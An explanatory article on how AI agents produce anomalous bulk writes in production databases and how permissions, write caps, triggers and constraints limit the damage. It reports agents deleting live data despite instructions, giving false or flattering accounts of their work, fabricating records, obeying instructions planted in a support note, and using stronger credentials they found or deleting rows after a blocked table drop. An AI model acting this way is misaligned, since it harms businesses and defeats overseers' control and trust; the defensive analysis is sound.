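# Detecting and limiting anomalous bulk writes by AI agents in production databases

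## How an agent's bulk write goes wrong

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Some of these actions are writes, which create, change or delete records in a database. Businesses increasingly let agents write to their production systems, the live systems that their operations depend on. Many of these are also systems of record, databases that an organisation treats as the authoritative account of something, such as its invoices or customers. If the invoice ledger wrongly shows that the business owes a supplier £4,200, the accounts department will pay it.

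Ang, Huang and colleagues observe in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) that most agents that work with data still only read it. An agent that estimates last quarter's revenue from financial statements produces only an answer, which a person can check. Once an agent handles the filing itself, each step changes accounting records, overwrites earlier filings or submits a legally binding document. Ang and colleagues conclude that the value of automation then depends more on what happens when agents fail than on what they can accomplish.

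### Transactions and the routes into a database

A relational database stores records as rows in tables and groups changes to those rows into transactions. It applies either all of a transaction's changes or none of them. The changes become permanent and visible to everyone else when the transaction commits. Cancelling a transaction before it commits leaves the data unchanged, but repairing the data afterwards requires another write to the database.

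A database transaction guarantees that either all of its changes are saved or none are, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes are right. If an agent enters the same eighty invoices twice, the second transaction commits just as the first did. A run (one execution of an agent's task, with all the writes it makes) also usually involves more than one transaction. An agent that sends 1,000 invoices as 1,000 separate requests commits 1,000 times. If it crashes after number 600, the ledger holds 600 invoices, and whoever restarts the agent has to find out where it stopped.

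Agents write to databases by three routes. The most direct is SQL, the language for querying and changing relational databases. One SQL statement can alter every row of a table, and it bypasses any checks built into the business's own applications. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), a paper on where such checks belong, describes agents that send statements straight to the database, often with only the schema, the formal description of its tables and columns, to guide them. The code they run is frequently discarded after a single task, so nobody reviews it and no rules accumulate in it.

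An agent can instead call an application's programming interface, or API. The agent sends a request such as "create invoice" over the network, and the application runs its own checks, writes the row and sends a reply. Any request or reply can be lost on the way. The remaining route is the application's screens, where the agent fills in forms and presses buttons as a clerk would. Screen work is slow, which limits the damage per hour, but the agent has to judge from the look of the page whether the record was saved.

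### What makes a bulk write anomalous

An anomalous bulk write is a run that creates, changes or deletes many records when its task does not justify their number or content. Whether the write fits the task matters more than its size. For example, creating 80 surplus invoices is much worse than legitimately writing 200,000 rows in an afternoon to move a company's customer list to a new system.

The errors come in four kinds, and each leaves a different trace:

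- Excess records are rows that should not exist, either because they repeat another row or because no source item (the document, message or event that a record is supposed to represent) stands behind them.
- Wrong contents are rows that should exist but hold a false amount, date or name. The row count is correct, so counting rows will never reveal them.
- Missing records leave no trace in the database at all. Only someone who knows what should have arrived can notice the gap.
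- Unrequested changes and deletions affect records outside the task, often old ones that nobody was planning to look at.

A single run can produce all four. Extra and missing records cancel out in a total, so a run that duplicates 30 invoices and skips 30 others ends with the expected number of rows.

### From one fault to many records

The best-studied cause is a retry. Suppose an agent sends a request to create an invoice and receives no reply before its time limit runs out. The request may have been lost, or the application may have created the invoice and only the confirmation was lost. The agent can't tell which happened, so it risks a duplicate if it sends the request again and a missing record if it doesn't. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests this decision. It scores each choice by replaying it in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent had seen, so a lucky guess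 earns no credit. Some models' choices depended on the order of the options, which has nothing to do with the risk. When the guarantees about looking up an earlier request were vague, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if retrying was listed first. The effect came mainly from two of the four synthetic tasks, so its size may not carry over to other work.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured how often agents duplicate a write when its confirmation goes missing. Frontier models explicitly instructed to act exactly once produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked the state of the system before trying again. Weaker models produced one in 18%. The best models can therefore largely handle a missing confirmation when they can see it, but often they can't, because many programs between a model and the network resend failed requests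 without notifying the model. In the same experiments, this hidden resending cut the share of episodes with exactly one write from 72% to 50%. A standard remedy is the idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that a repeat creates nothing new. The agent's own report is little help in finding duplicates afterwards, since the agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes that produced one.

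Retries of single requests rarely add up to a bulk error. If one request in a hundred loses its confirmation on a day with 1,000 invoices, ten confirmations go missing, which means about two duplicates at the weaker models' rate. Large numbers of duplicates occur when one request carries a whole batch, so that a single retry enters eighty invoices again, or when retries run in a loop with no limit.

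Loops can also fail without a timeout. APIs return long lists in pages, say 100 invoices at a time, with a marker for where the next page starts. If the agent's code does not pass that marker on, every request returns page one, and the agent keeps entering the same 100 invoices because it stops only at an empty page. After fifty rounds, the ledger holds 5,000 rows for 100 invoices. Systems that number pages by position can cause smaller errors. If a new invoice is added at the top of the list between page requests, every item moves down one place, and the agent reads the last invoice of page one again as the first of page two. If someone deletes an invoice instead, the items move up and the agent skips one.

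An SQL update specifies a change and a condition that selects the rows to change, so an overly broad condition does its damage in a single statement. *MATRA* (2026), a study of how systems built on the agent software OpenClaw can fail, describes a hypothetical booking platform on which an agent writes a query to cancel old bookings. The query selects everything older than 90 days, including bookings that customers have paid for and the company has confirmed. The database executes it because it is valid SQL. The agent has misread what the columns mean to the business, with no attacker involved. Such a misreading does harm only if the resulting query runs and modifies data. Most nonsense queries fail one of those conditions, but the ones that meet both look reasonable, which makes them hard to catch by eye.

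A failed match also creates excess records, though less directly. Before an agent enters an invoice, it looks up the supplier. If the invoice has "Müller GmbH" and the database has "Mueller GmbH", the lookup may return nothing. Many such tasks include a rule to create a supplier if none exists, so the agent creates one and attaches the invoice to it. The company now has two records for the same supplier, with the payment history split between them. A run over several thousand invoices creates a duplicate for every variant spelling that the lookup fails to match.

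Language models seem prone to this kind of confusion. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested several leading models on ServiceNow, a platform on which large organisations manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. They traced 73.5% of errors to models that put a human-readable name where the system needed a record's unique identifier. They did not count how many duplicate records this would cause, and an API that requires a valid identifier would reject many of the requests. The opposite mistake, treating two different things as the same, is less likely to be rejected. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), on agents that query company databases, warns of identifier columns that exist in two tables with different meanings, such as an account number in one and a service identifier in the other. Matching on that column returns the wrong record without raising an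 error, and an agent that then writes to the record may enter a correct amount on the wrong account.

Agents also mistake production for a test copy. Programs usually find their database through a setting that holds its address. Replit, whose service builds and hosts software from plain-language instructions, names that setting DATABASE_URL in both development and production, and changes only the value. This common practice lets the same code run in both places, but it also means that the code looks the same whichever database it will change. According to Replit's documentation, development data can include test accounts and sample records. If an agent writes two hundred sample invoices to the live ledger instead of a test database, the ledger will show debts that nobody owes.

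An agent may also make up values. If an invoice lacks a due date and the database rejects rows without one, the model may supply a plausible date. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* reports a similar problem when language models wrote SQL under six rules that the schema did not contain. In several cases, the SQL included placeholder values with no warning that they were placeholders. Executed as written, it would have corrupted the data without any error message. One placeholder is easy to repair, but a script can put the same one into every row of a run.

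The last cause in this group is an attacker. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in the data as an instruction. *MATRA* describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a web page. A developer later asks the agent to read the page, and the agent runs a database query that nobody in the company wanted. That query only reads data and does its harm by overloading the database, but a planted instruction could also trigger a write. An agent that enters supplier invoices is more exposed than most because it regularly reads documents from outsiders.

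### Business rules that multiply a write

All of these faults start with the agent or with what it reads, but the system it writes to can add to them. Business software contains automatic rules that fire when a record changes. For example, a new invoice starts an approval, the approval notifies a manager, and the notification creates a history entry. Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, stress that each organisation writes its own rules, which are not part of the platform, and revises them over time, so a model cannot have learned them in training.

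The ServiceNow system that Gupta and colleagues used has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are longer automatic procedures. In one of their examples, an agent updates a single incident, the record of one IT problem. The agent makes one request and sees one reply, but the platform's audit log, which records each change, shows 88 entries across four tables, 78 for newly created data and 10 for modifications. Each entry stands for one field, so the number of new records is well below 78.

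Most such cascades are wanted, and they are the reason companies buy the software. But they can multiply an error. If an agent enters eighty invoices twice, it may also start eighty surplus approvals and send eighty surplus notifications, and deleting the duplicate invoices will not necessarily remove those. A cascade can also produce a wrong result from a correct write. Gupta and colleagues built a case in which an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Each assignment is allowed on its own, but the first takes the employee past three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which takes away equipment the employee is no longer cleared to have. The agent receives a success message for each assignment and no sign that anything else happened.

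Gupta and colleagues also tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 50 longer tasks with constraints of this sort. When the agents saw only the ordinary replies, they finished 22% to 38% of the tasks, but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. With access to the audit log, they finished 14% to 30% without breaking one. With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task, and these models are no longer the strongest available. Newer ones would probably do better, but part of the problem would remain because an agent can't read about a consequence that no message reports.

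Mishra and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. Their agent could read the rule definitions and experiment on the system beforehand, and its predictions of what an action would change overlapped with the true changes by 76% to 90%, depending on the model. However, their system had 25 rules, not 4,000, and when the researchers switched one rule off, all three models they tested still included it in their descriptions of the system. The platform's audit log would also be of limited use in a later investigation, because it showed that a field had changed but not which rule had changed it, and it had no entries for newly created records. Gupta and colleagues' log did list created data, so what a log records seems to depend on its configuration.

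### The Replit case of July 2025

The best-known case of an agent damaging a production database is a deletion, but it also involved excess records, a part that most retellings get wrong. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent and posting about his progress. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly on 20 July. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) lists the original posts with their dates. The usual version of the story combines claims from three sources that do not deserve equal weight.

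Lemkin reported that he had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to leave things alone. SaaStr later said that the application used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Lemkin also reported that he recovered the data using the platform's rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier state.

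Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, confirmed that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He announced automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. His statement did not include the number of records lost or an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

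Nearly everything else comes from the agent's own messages. The figures of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies appear in a list that the agent produced when Lemkin asked what it had done, according to Tom's Hardware. SaaStr later printed the same figures, which makes them credible, but this is not an independent count. The agent also said that it "panicked" on seeing empty query results. That explanation deserves much less trust, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's published guide already stated that a rollback includes database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. Ignorance therefore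 explains the false statement at least as well as deceit does. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

Lemkin also said in a video that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) lists among "other errors". His account, as The Register gives it, does not say that the agent invented these people to hide the deletion. He did complain that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, but The Register places that complaint before the discovery of the deletion. Some headlines combined the two events. One listed under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* says the tool wiped the database, fabricated 4,000 users and lied "to cover its tracks". Masad's quoted statement does not mention the 4,000 entries,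 so the evidence for them is Lemkin's report alone. It is still among the few public reports of an agent creating thousands of fictitious records.

### Why deletions dominate the public record

The cases that drew attention in 2026 were also deletions. In March, an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The duplicates were apparently of infrastructure, not database rows. In April, an agent that was supposed to work in a test environment wiped the database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. Documented 2026 cases of an agent filling a business's database with thousands of surplus or false rows are hard to find.

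The largest available count shows the same pattern. For the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Their paper, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, lists 137 incidents of real-world damage: 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 19 financial losses and 23 cases of "silent integrity failure". The last group includes fabricated records, fake test results and the silent undoing of people's work, with no separate figure for fabricated records. A language model first sorted the reports, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, so the totals call for some caution. The company has a less obvious interest in the ratio of deletions to silent failures, which is nearly three to one.

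Known cases don't show that agents delete records more often than they duplicate them, because deletions are more likely to be noticed and reported. Someone, usually a customer, notices a deleted database within minutes. A company learns of duplicate invoices when a supplier returns a payment, if that happens at all, and then corrects its books without telling anyone. Loops become public mainly because of their cost. Halamish and Tokarev describe one that made 2.3 million API calls in a weekend, about 13 per second, and it entered their collection because of a $47,000 bill. If those calls had been free and each had created a record, the case might never have become public. Laboratory tests can also miss duplicates. The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested record exists, so an agent that creates it twice passes. There is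 currently no good estimate of how often agents create excess or wrong records in real businesses.

### An invented day of invoice entry

Few real cases are available, so the figures here come from an invented example. Suppose a company uses an agent to enter supplier invoices into its ledger. On normal days the agent writes an average of 1,000 rows, with a standard deviation of 50. The standard deviation measures how far the daily count tends to stray from its average. If the counts follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall between 950 and 1,050 rows.

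One day 1,020 invoices arrive, and the agent's work ends like this:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Invoices that arrived | 1,020 |
| Invoices entered with the right amount | 975 |
| Invoices entered with a wrong amount | 15 |
| Invoices missed | 30 |
| Extra rows from entering an invoice a second time | 80 |
| Extra rows with no source invoice | 10 |
| Rows written in total | 1,080 |

The agent entered 990 of the 1,020 invoices, plus 80 repeats and 10 rows without a source, for a total of 1,080 rows. A manager who compares that total with the number of invoices sees a surplus of only 60, because the 30 missing invoices offset some of the 90 extra rows. The wrong amounts in 15 other rows don't affect the count. Altogether, 105 of the 1,080 rows are faulty, close to one in ten, and the 30 missing invoices will go unpaid until a supplier complains. Ordinary faults could have caused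 all of these errors, such as one retried batch of 80, a partly skipped page, a few sample records from a test, and some misread figures.

On another day the same agent gets caught in a retry loop and writes 40,000 rows in two hours, as many as it normally writes in forty days.

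## Limiting what the agent's account can write

An agent told not to delete records can still delete them if its account has permission. A program logs in to a database with an account, and the database checks that account's permissions before executing a statement. If the account isn't permitted to delete invoices, the deletion fails, whether the agent misread its task, obeyed a planted instruction or ignored a warning in its prompt. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that permissions, not instructions, determine how much damage an agent can do, because a warning doesn't change what the process can access.

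The best-known deletions fit this argument. By Lemkin's account, Replit's agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had "violated every principle I was given", according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. That confession may not be reliable, but the deletion shows that the agent's access token (a string that works like a password for an API) had permission to delete live data. The same request would have failed with a token valid only for the test environment.

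*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends designing every control as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. The paper covers agents that manage clusters of servers and reports no measurements. Its reasoning also applies to databases, because a missing permission stops an agent whether it is confused or hostile.

Permissions are also easier to check than prompts. A company that relies on prompts has to include the right rules for each agent in every request, and a mistake in assembling one prompt removes the protection without raising an error. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) recommends keeping the rules in a single policy file outside the model, where people can read and test them. It points out that databases have long enforced permissions this way, without relying on applications to include instructions in their queries.

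The principle of least privilege is to give an account only the permissions its task needs. Phones, for example, let each app access only its own files. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

### Building a narrow account

The first step is to give each agent its own account. An agent that uses the application's login can do everything the application can, and the audit log doesn't show which writes came from the agent and which from staff. When an agent works on behalf of an employee, Podala Narasimha suggests limiting the agent to the rights that both it and the employee hold. Otherwise a clerk who isn't allowed to approve payments could ask the agent to approve them.

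Jarmak recommends making the agent's ordinary account read-only and using a separate, narrower account for writes. The agent can have fairly broad read access, except to confidential data. Jarmak cites one organisation whose agents made decisions from incomplete information when they had too little access. For example, if the invoice agent can't read the existing invoices, it can't check whether an invoice is already there, and the restriction leads to duplicates.

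Writing needs more care. In SQL, the GRANT command gives an account specific operations on specific tables, and in some databases on specific columns:

```sql
GRANT INSERT (supplier_id, invoice_number, amount, due_date)
ON invoices TO invoice_writer;
```

An account with only this right can add invoices and fill in four of their columns. It can't change or delete an existing invoice, and it can't mark a new one as approved, because the approval column isn't one of the four. It also can't create suppliers, so when the lookup for "Müller GmbH" fails, the agent gets an error and somebody has to fix the spelling, but the company doesn't get a duplicate supplier record.

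Some agents need to change existing records, but a grant on a whole table is very broad. Row-level security narrows it. The administrator writes a condition for the account, such as "only invoices that are still drafts", and the database applies it to every statement from that account. In PostgreSQL, one condition can govern which existing rows the account may access and another which new rows it may write. An update with no WHERE clause would still change every draft, but it couldn't change an invoice that the company has already paid. The table's owner is exempt by default, so the agent's account should not own the table.

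A stricter option is to deny the agent direct access to the tables and let it call only stored procedures, which are small programs inside the database. A procedure called "enter invoice" might accept one supplier, number, amount and date, check them, and write one row using the permissions of the procedure's owner. The agent then cannot issue a single command that updates every invoice. This protection disappears if the procedure accepts SQL from the agent and executes it. Procedures also take work to write and maintain, and people disagree about how narrow an agent's tools should be.

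Rights can also expire. For an unusual write, Jarmak suggests granting one action on one target for a limited time. For example, an agent that has to correct one supplier's due dates could receive write access to those dates for fifteen minutes. However, PostgreSQL checks a password's expiry date only at login, so a session that is already open continues after that date unless something closes it.

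An account can have more access than its administrator realises. For example, it may be unable to delete invoices but able to take on another role that can. Jarmak therefore recommends testing that the database refuses a forbidden write, and that a permitted write works while similar destructive ones still fail. Any change to roles or tools calls for new tests. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for these practices consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison.

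When an agent works through an application's screens or API, the application usually connects to the database with its own powerful account, so database permissions apply to that account rather than to the agent. The agent's limits then have to come from its user role inside the application, and many applications offer only a few broad roles.

### What happened when researchers tested permissions

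Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu ran a controlled comparison for *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, using a synthetic online shop with production data and a staging area, which is a test copy. One part of the experiment used a script and the other used live agents.

The scripted part used no language model. The researchers wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, and ran them on four relational databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) under five setups. The first used the account that a new installation provides, which usually has full privileges. The second used the least-privilege account described in each vendor's documentation. The third and fourth kept the powerful account but added a simple or a stronger denylist, a filter that blocks statements matching forbidden patterns. The fifth combined least privilege with the stronger denylist.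 The researchers also varied the preparation for recovery.

The live part consisted of 9,468 trials with six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The agents worked on nine database systems and received ordinary requests with a hidden hazard. One request said that staging was full of junk from old tests and asked the agent to clean it up. Another said that the disk was 95% full and asked the agent to free up space. The researchers marked every fiftieth production record and compared the database before and after each trial to see whether any marked records had been deleted or changed without justification. In this part, they tested only the default and least-privilege accounts, not the filters.

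The percentages below come from the four models in the main set. Each is the share of 432 trials in which original records were permanently lost, counting records the agent wrongly altered as lost.

| System | Default account | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |

Least privilege eliminated the losses on Valkey and Kafka but made almost no difference on the other two systems, because of which operations it blocked. Valkey is an in-memory data store in which one short command empties a whole numbered database. In most of the Valkey losses, an agent that was supposed to reset staging issued such a command and emptied production. The least-privilege account had no right to run these commands, so the losses stopped. Kafka stores streams of messages in groups called topics. Most of the losses there came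 from deleting messages or whole topics, and the least-privilege account could do neither.

On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account could not drop or empty a table in one command, but it could still update and delete rows, as the vendors' guidance allows. Those permitted operations caused most of the damage. Under the default account, 21 PostgreSQL trials lost original records, and in 11 of them the agent had obeyed an instruction, planted in a support note, to delete all cancelled orders. The count was also 11 under the restricted account. In the disk-space task, some agents were refused permission to drop or empty a table and then deleted rows from it with an ordinary DELETE, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

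The scripted mistakes followed the same pattern. Least privilege stopped all twelve attempts to drop a table or similar object and all nine harmful changes to a table's structure. It stopped three of the twelve mass deletions and none of the six mass updates, because an account allowed to update one row of a table can normally update every row. None of the setups stopped a clean-up meant for staging that the script ran against production.

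That last failure was possible because a single account could write to both staging and production. An account with rights only in staging would have failed at once, and an account that can only insert invoices would have failed at every mass update. Kaya and colleagues tested the setups that vendors document, not the narrower ones that column grants, row conditions and procedures make possible. Their results are a good reason to restrict accounts further than those setups do, but much weaker evidence that permissions in general don't work.

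How much an administrator can withhold also depends on the product, because vendors bundle rights differently. In Cassandra, the permission to insert rows also lets an account update rows, delete them and empty the table. MongoDB's standard read-and-write role includes the right to drop a collection, its equivalent of a table, so withholding that right requires a custom role.

Least privilege had little effect on ordinary work. On simple control tasks, such as marking one order as shipped, the success rate fell by at most nine percentage points, and no difference was statistically clear. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, however, the models failed most of the control tasks even with full rights, so the test could not have shown a drop caused by least privilege there. Some agents used stronger credentials they came across, so restricting an agent's account offers little protection if the agent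 can read the password to a more powerful one.

### How far to trust these results

The study is a preprint by a team that develops a database tool, with published data and code. The team tested small models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and no commercial agents. Stronger models might avoid some of these mistakes, but the scripted results don't depend on a model.

The choice of measure matters more. The measure the researchers registered in advance also counted the loss of a backup copy of the orders table. Least privilege looks far better by that measure, with losses falling from 13.7% to 5.1% of trials on PostgreSQL and from 15.3% to 6.9% on MySQL. But more than half of the trials with losses under default accounts lost only the backup copy. In many of these, the agent had followed a request to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. Counting only original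 records comes closer to what a business would regard as damage, but the researchers chose that measure after seeing their results, so it is exploratory.

The 432 trials per figure are also weaker evidence than 432 independent trials would be, because they cover only twelve tasks, each in three wordings, and repeated runs of the same task nearly always ended the same way. When the researchers treated each task as a single observation and corrected for multiple comparisons, no system showed a statistically clear effect, not even Valkey. Valkey's losses were also largely due to the test layout, which put production data in the database where every connection starts. The pattern is convincing mainly because the mechanism is clear. The database rejects any operation that the account doesn't have permission to perform.

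The main measure also misses harmful bulk inserts, because it counts only records that disappeared or changed. An agent that entered every order twice would have scored as harmless.

### Why the filter did better on mass updates

The stronger denylist stopped all six mass updates and six of the twelve mass deletions, while least privilege stopped none of the updates and three of the deletions. At first sight, this suggests that filtering the agent's statements prevents bulk errors better than restricting its permissions.

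The filter checks the text of each statement. The condition in an SQL update begins with the word WHERE, and an update without one changes every row in the table. Permissions usually don't distinguish between updates with and without a condition, but a filter can refuse those without one. Both mass updates in the scripted part lacked a condition, and the stronger filter had a rule against such updates. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that the same people wrote the rule and the mistakes in the same week. The perfect score therefore shows that the rule works on the form it targets, but it is little evidence of how the filter would handle mistakes those people did not have in mind.

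It is easy to write other statements that have a condition and still change every row, such as "Update all invoices whose number is greater than zero." The query that cancelled paid bookings in *MATRA*'s example also had a condition, so a rule against missing conditions would have allowed it. The filter also missed all three disguised statements that the researchers had written to get past it. Kaya and colleagues recommend using a denylist in addition to least privilege, not as a replacement for it, which seems right. A rule against updates without a condition is easy to add and catches a real mistake, but the danger depends on how many rows a statement changes, which is hard to judge from its wording.

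### Capping the number of rows

A write cap is a limit, enforced outside the agent, on how many records the agent may change in a run or a period. An update of 40,000 rows exceeds a cap of 1,500 however the agent writes the query. A cap also covers inserts, which matters for an invoice agent because inserting is the one permission it can't work without. Podala Narasimha lists rate limits, budgets and automatic cut-offs among the principles for containing agents, but doesn't describe a cap on rows. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore, includes an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated queries among its examples. Neither work measures how well a limit performs, so the case for caps rests on how they work.

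A trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a table changes, can enforce a cap inside the database. After each statement, the trigger adds the number of rows changed to a total for that run. If the total exceeds the cap, the trigger raises an error, and the database cancels the whole transaction. The agent must not be able to edit the total or disable the trigger. The trigger should identify the run by its login rather than by a label the agent supplies, because the agent could start a new total by changing the label.

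A trigger applies to every write to the table, whichever route the write takes. Podala Narasimha similarly notes that in server clusters, a rule in the server still holds when an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. However, in PostgreSQL, `TRUNCATE` empties a table without firing its `DELETE` triggers, so the agent's account should not have permission to use it. A shared total also slows parallel writes, because each one has to wait to update the same number.

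A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the database and passes statements along. It can add up the number of rows the database reports each statement changed. To prevent a bulk write, the proxy must open a transaction before passing statements along and hold back the commit until it has checked the count. Otherwise, the changes are already permanent by the time it gets the count. The count also leaves out rows that the database's triggers changed in response. The agent must have no other access to the database, since the proxy can't count writes that bypass it.

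For agents that use an application's API, a gateway can limit writes in a similar way. Gateways commonly limit the number of requests, but one request can carry eighty invoices, so the gateway has to count the invoices in each request. Its count may still be much smaller than the number of rows that change, because it leaves out the approvals and notifications that the application creates afterwards.

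The period over which a cap counts rows matters as much as where the cap is placed. A per-transaction cap is the simplest to build, because the trigger's total can reset at every commit, but it is also the easiest to defeat. An agent that writes 40,000 rows in 80 transactions of 500 never exceeds a cap of 500 rows per transaction. This can happen without any intent to evade the cap, because ordinary programs split large jobs into batches, and an agent that sends each invoice as a separate request writes one row at a time. A per-transaction cap is still useful against a single bad statement, such as an update that hits a whole table.

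A cap per run limits the total writes across batches, but many schedulers automatically restart a job that ends in an error, and each restart would bring a new allowance. An hourly cap on the account limits the total across restarts as well. Reaching that cap should lock the account until a person has looked at the problem. If the cap only blocks writes until the hour is over, the faulty loop resumes when the next hour begins.

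Caps should also differ by operation. An agent that enters 1,000 invoices a day may have to correct five of them and should never delete any. A single limit of 1,500 for all changes would let it delete 1,500 invoices. It makes more sense to allow 1,500 inserts and perhaps 20 updates, and to withhold permission to delete. An unusually large job, such as moving 200,000 customer records to a new system, would exceed any cap designed for daily work, so an administrator has to raise the limit for that run and make sure it returns to normal afterwards.

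### A cap of 1,500 on the invoice agent

In the invented example, the agent normally writes about 1,000 rows in its daily run, so a cap of 1,500 rows per run leaves room for an unusually busy day. The retry loop, which would write 40,000 rows in two hours, adds about 333 a minute and reaches the cap after four and a half minutes. The cap keeps the other 38,500 rows out of the ledger, but the first 1,500 have already committed, and someone has to find and remove the wrong ones. A cap of 1,500 rows per hour that did not lock the account would have let through 3,000 over the two hours.

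On the day with 1,020 invoices, the agent writes 1,080 rows, and the cap doesn't stop it. Lowering the cap to 1,050 would block the last 30 rows, but it would also interrupt about one normal day in six. Those 30 rows might be correct invoices, with the 80 repeats already written that morning. Narrowing the account's permissions doesn't help either, because the 105 faulty rows and the 975 correct ones are all inserts into the table that the agent is supposed to fill.

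## Database rules that refuse bad records

An account that can only insert invoices can still insert the same invoice twice. To refuse the second copy, the database needs a rule about the records themselves, called a constraint. Once an administrator adds a constraint, the database checks every write against it and rejects any that break it.

Businesses have long kept most of their rules in application code. For example, an invoicing program checked whether an invoice already existed, and the database accepted whatever the program sent. Hasara Kalumin and Amol Deshpande, database researchers at the University of Maryland, argue in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that this made sense while code lasted and people who understood the rules reviewed it. An agent that writes its own SQL never runs that code. The database is then the last place that can stop a bad write with certainty,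 because its rules apply regardless of what the model checks. Kalumin and Deshpande concede that a shared program that handles every write could do the same job.

### The rules most databases enforce

On the invoice table, the common kinds of constraint look like this in PostgreSQL:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices
  ALTER COLUMN supplier_id SET NOT NULL,
  ALTER COLUMN invoice_number SET NOT NULL,
  ADD UNIQUE (supplier_id, invoice_number),
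  ADD FOREIGN KEY (supplier_id) REFERENCES suppliers (id),
  ADD CHECK (amount > 0);
```

`NOT NULL` rejects a row that lacks a value in that column. The unique key rejects a second row with the same supplier and invoice number. The foreign key rejects an invoice whose supplier isn't in the supplier table, and the check rejects an amount of zero or less. The unique key also depends on the `NOT NULL` rules, because PostgreSQL doesn't normally treat two missing values as equal. Without those rules, an agent could enter the same invoice any number of times by omitting its number.

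Rules that involve several rows or tables are much harder to enforce. For example, a company might want to prevent the invoices for a purchase order from exceeding the order's value. To enforce this, the database has to add up other rows at every write, but in PostgreSQL and most other systems a check can only look at one row. The SQL standard has included a command for broader rules, `CREATE ASSERTION`, since 1992. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major system that supports it, Oracle 26ai, and only with significant limitations. They attribute this lack of support to the high and unpredictable overhead of such checks.

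### Leaving the checks to the model

If the database can't enforce a rule, a company could describe it in the prompt and let the agent check. Kalumin and Deshpande tested this on a database of students, instructors and other people, with six rules that the schema did not contain. One required email addresses to be unique across three separate tables, and another limited each instructor to five advisees. For each rule, they described a single insert or update and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL, five times each. They ran the full set first without mentioning the rules and then with all six in the prompt, for 60 attempts in each condition.

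Without the rules, none of the 60 statements contained any check. No model could have guessed the limit of five advisees, but the models also failed to check that an ID was unused, which any database developer would expect to matter.

With the rules in the prompt, 40 of the 60 attempts attached a condition to the write, such as "insert this row only if no such ID exists". Another 15 checked first and raised an error on a violation, four had no guard, and one response was empty. If the condition on a write fails, the database writes nothing and raises no error, so an agent that doesn't check the number of affected rows will report the record as saved. In a bulk run, this turns a rule violation into a missing record, which is harder to find.

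The researchers read the SQL but did not run it against a live workload, and they used only one scenario for each rule. The results still show how much variation a company would have to accept. For one rule, the average statement grew from 16 words to 153 when the prompt contained the rules, and each version solved the problem differently.

### When two writers check at the same time

Most of the 15 statements that raised an error had another weakness that appears only when two writers are active at once. Suppose an instructor may have at most five advisees and already has four, and two agents each want to add one. Both count four, conclude that there is room, and commit. The instructor now has six advisees, although each agent checked correctly. This kind of race, which database researchers call write skew, can occur because under PostgreSQL's default settings a transaction can't see rows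 that another transaction has not yet committed.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) measured the same race condition on a shared budget. In one test, 256 operations tried to draw at the same time on a budget with room for 50 transfers. About 80 transfers went through when each operation checked the budget without coordinating with the others, compared with exactly 50 when the checks were coordinated.

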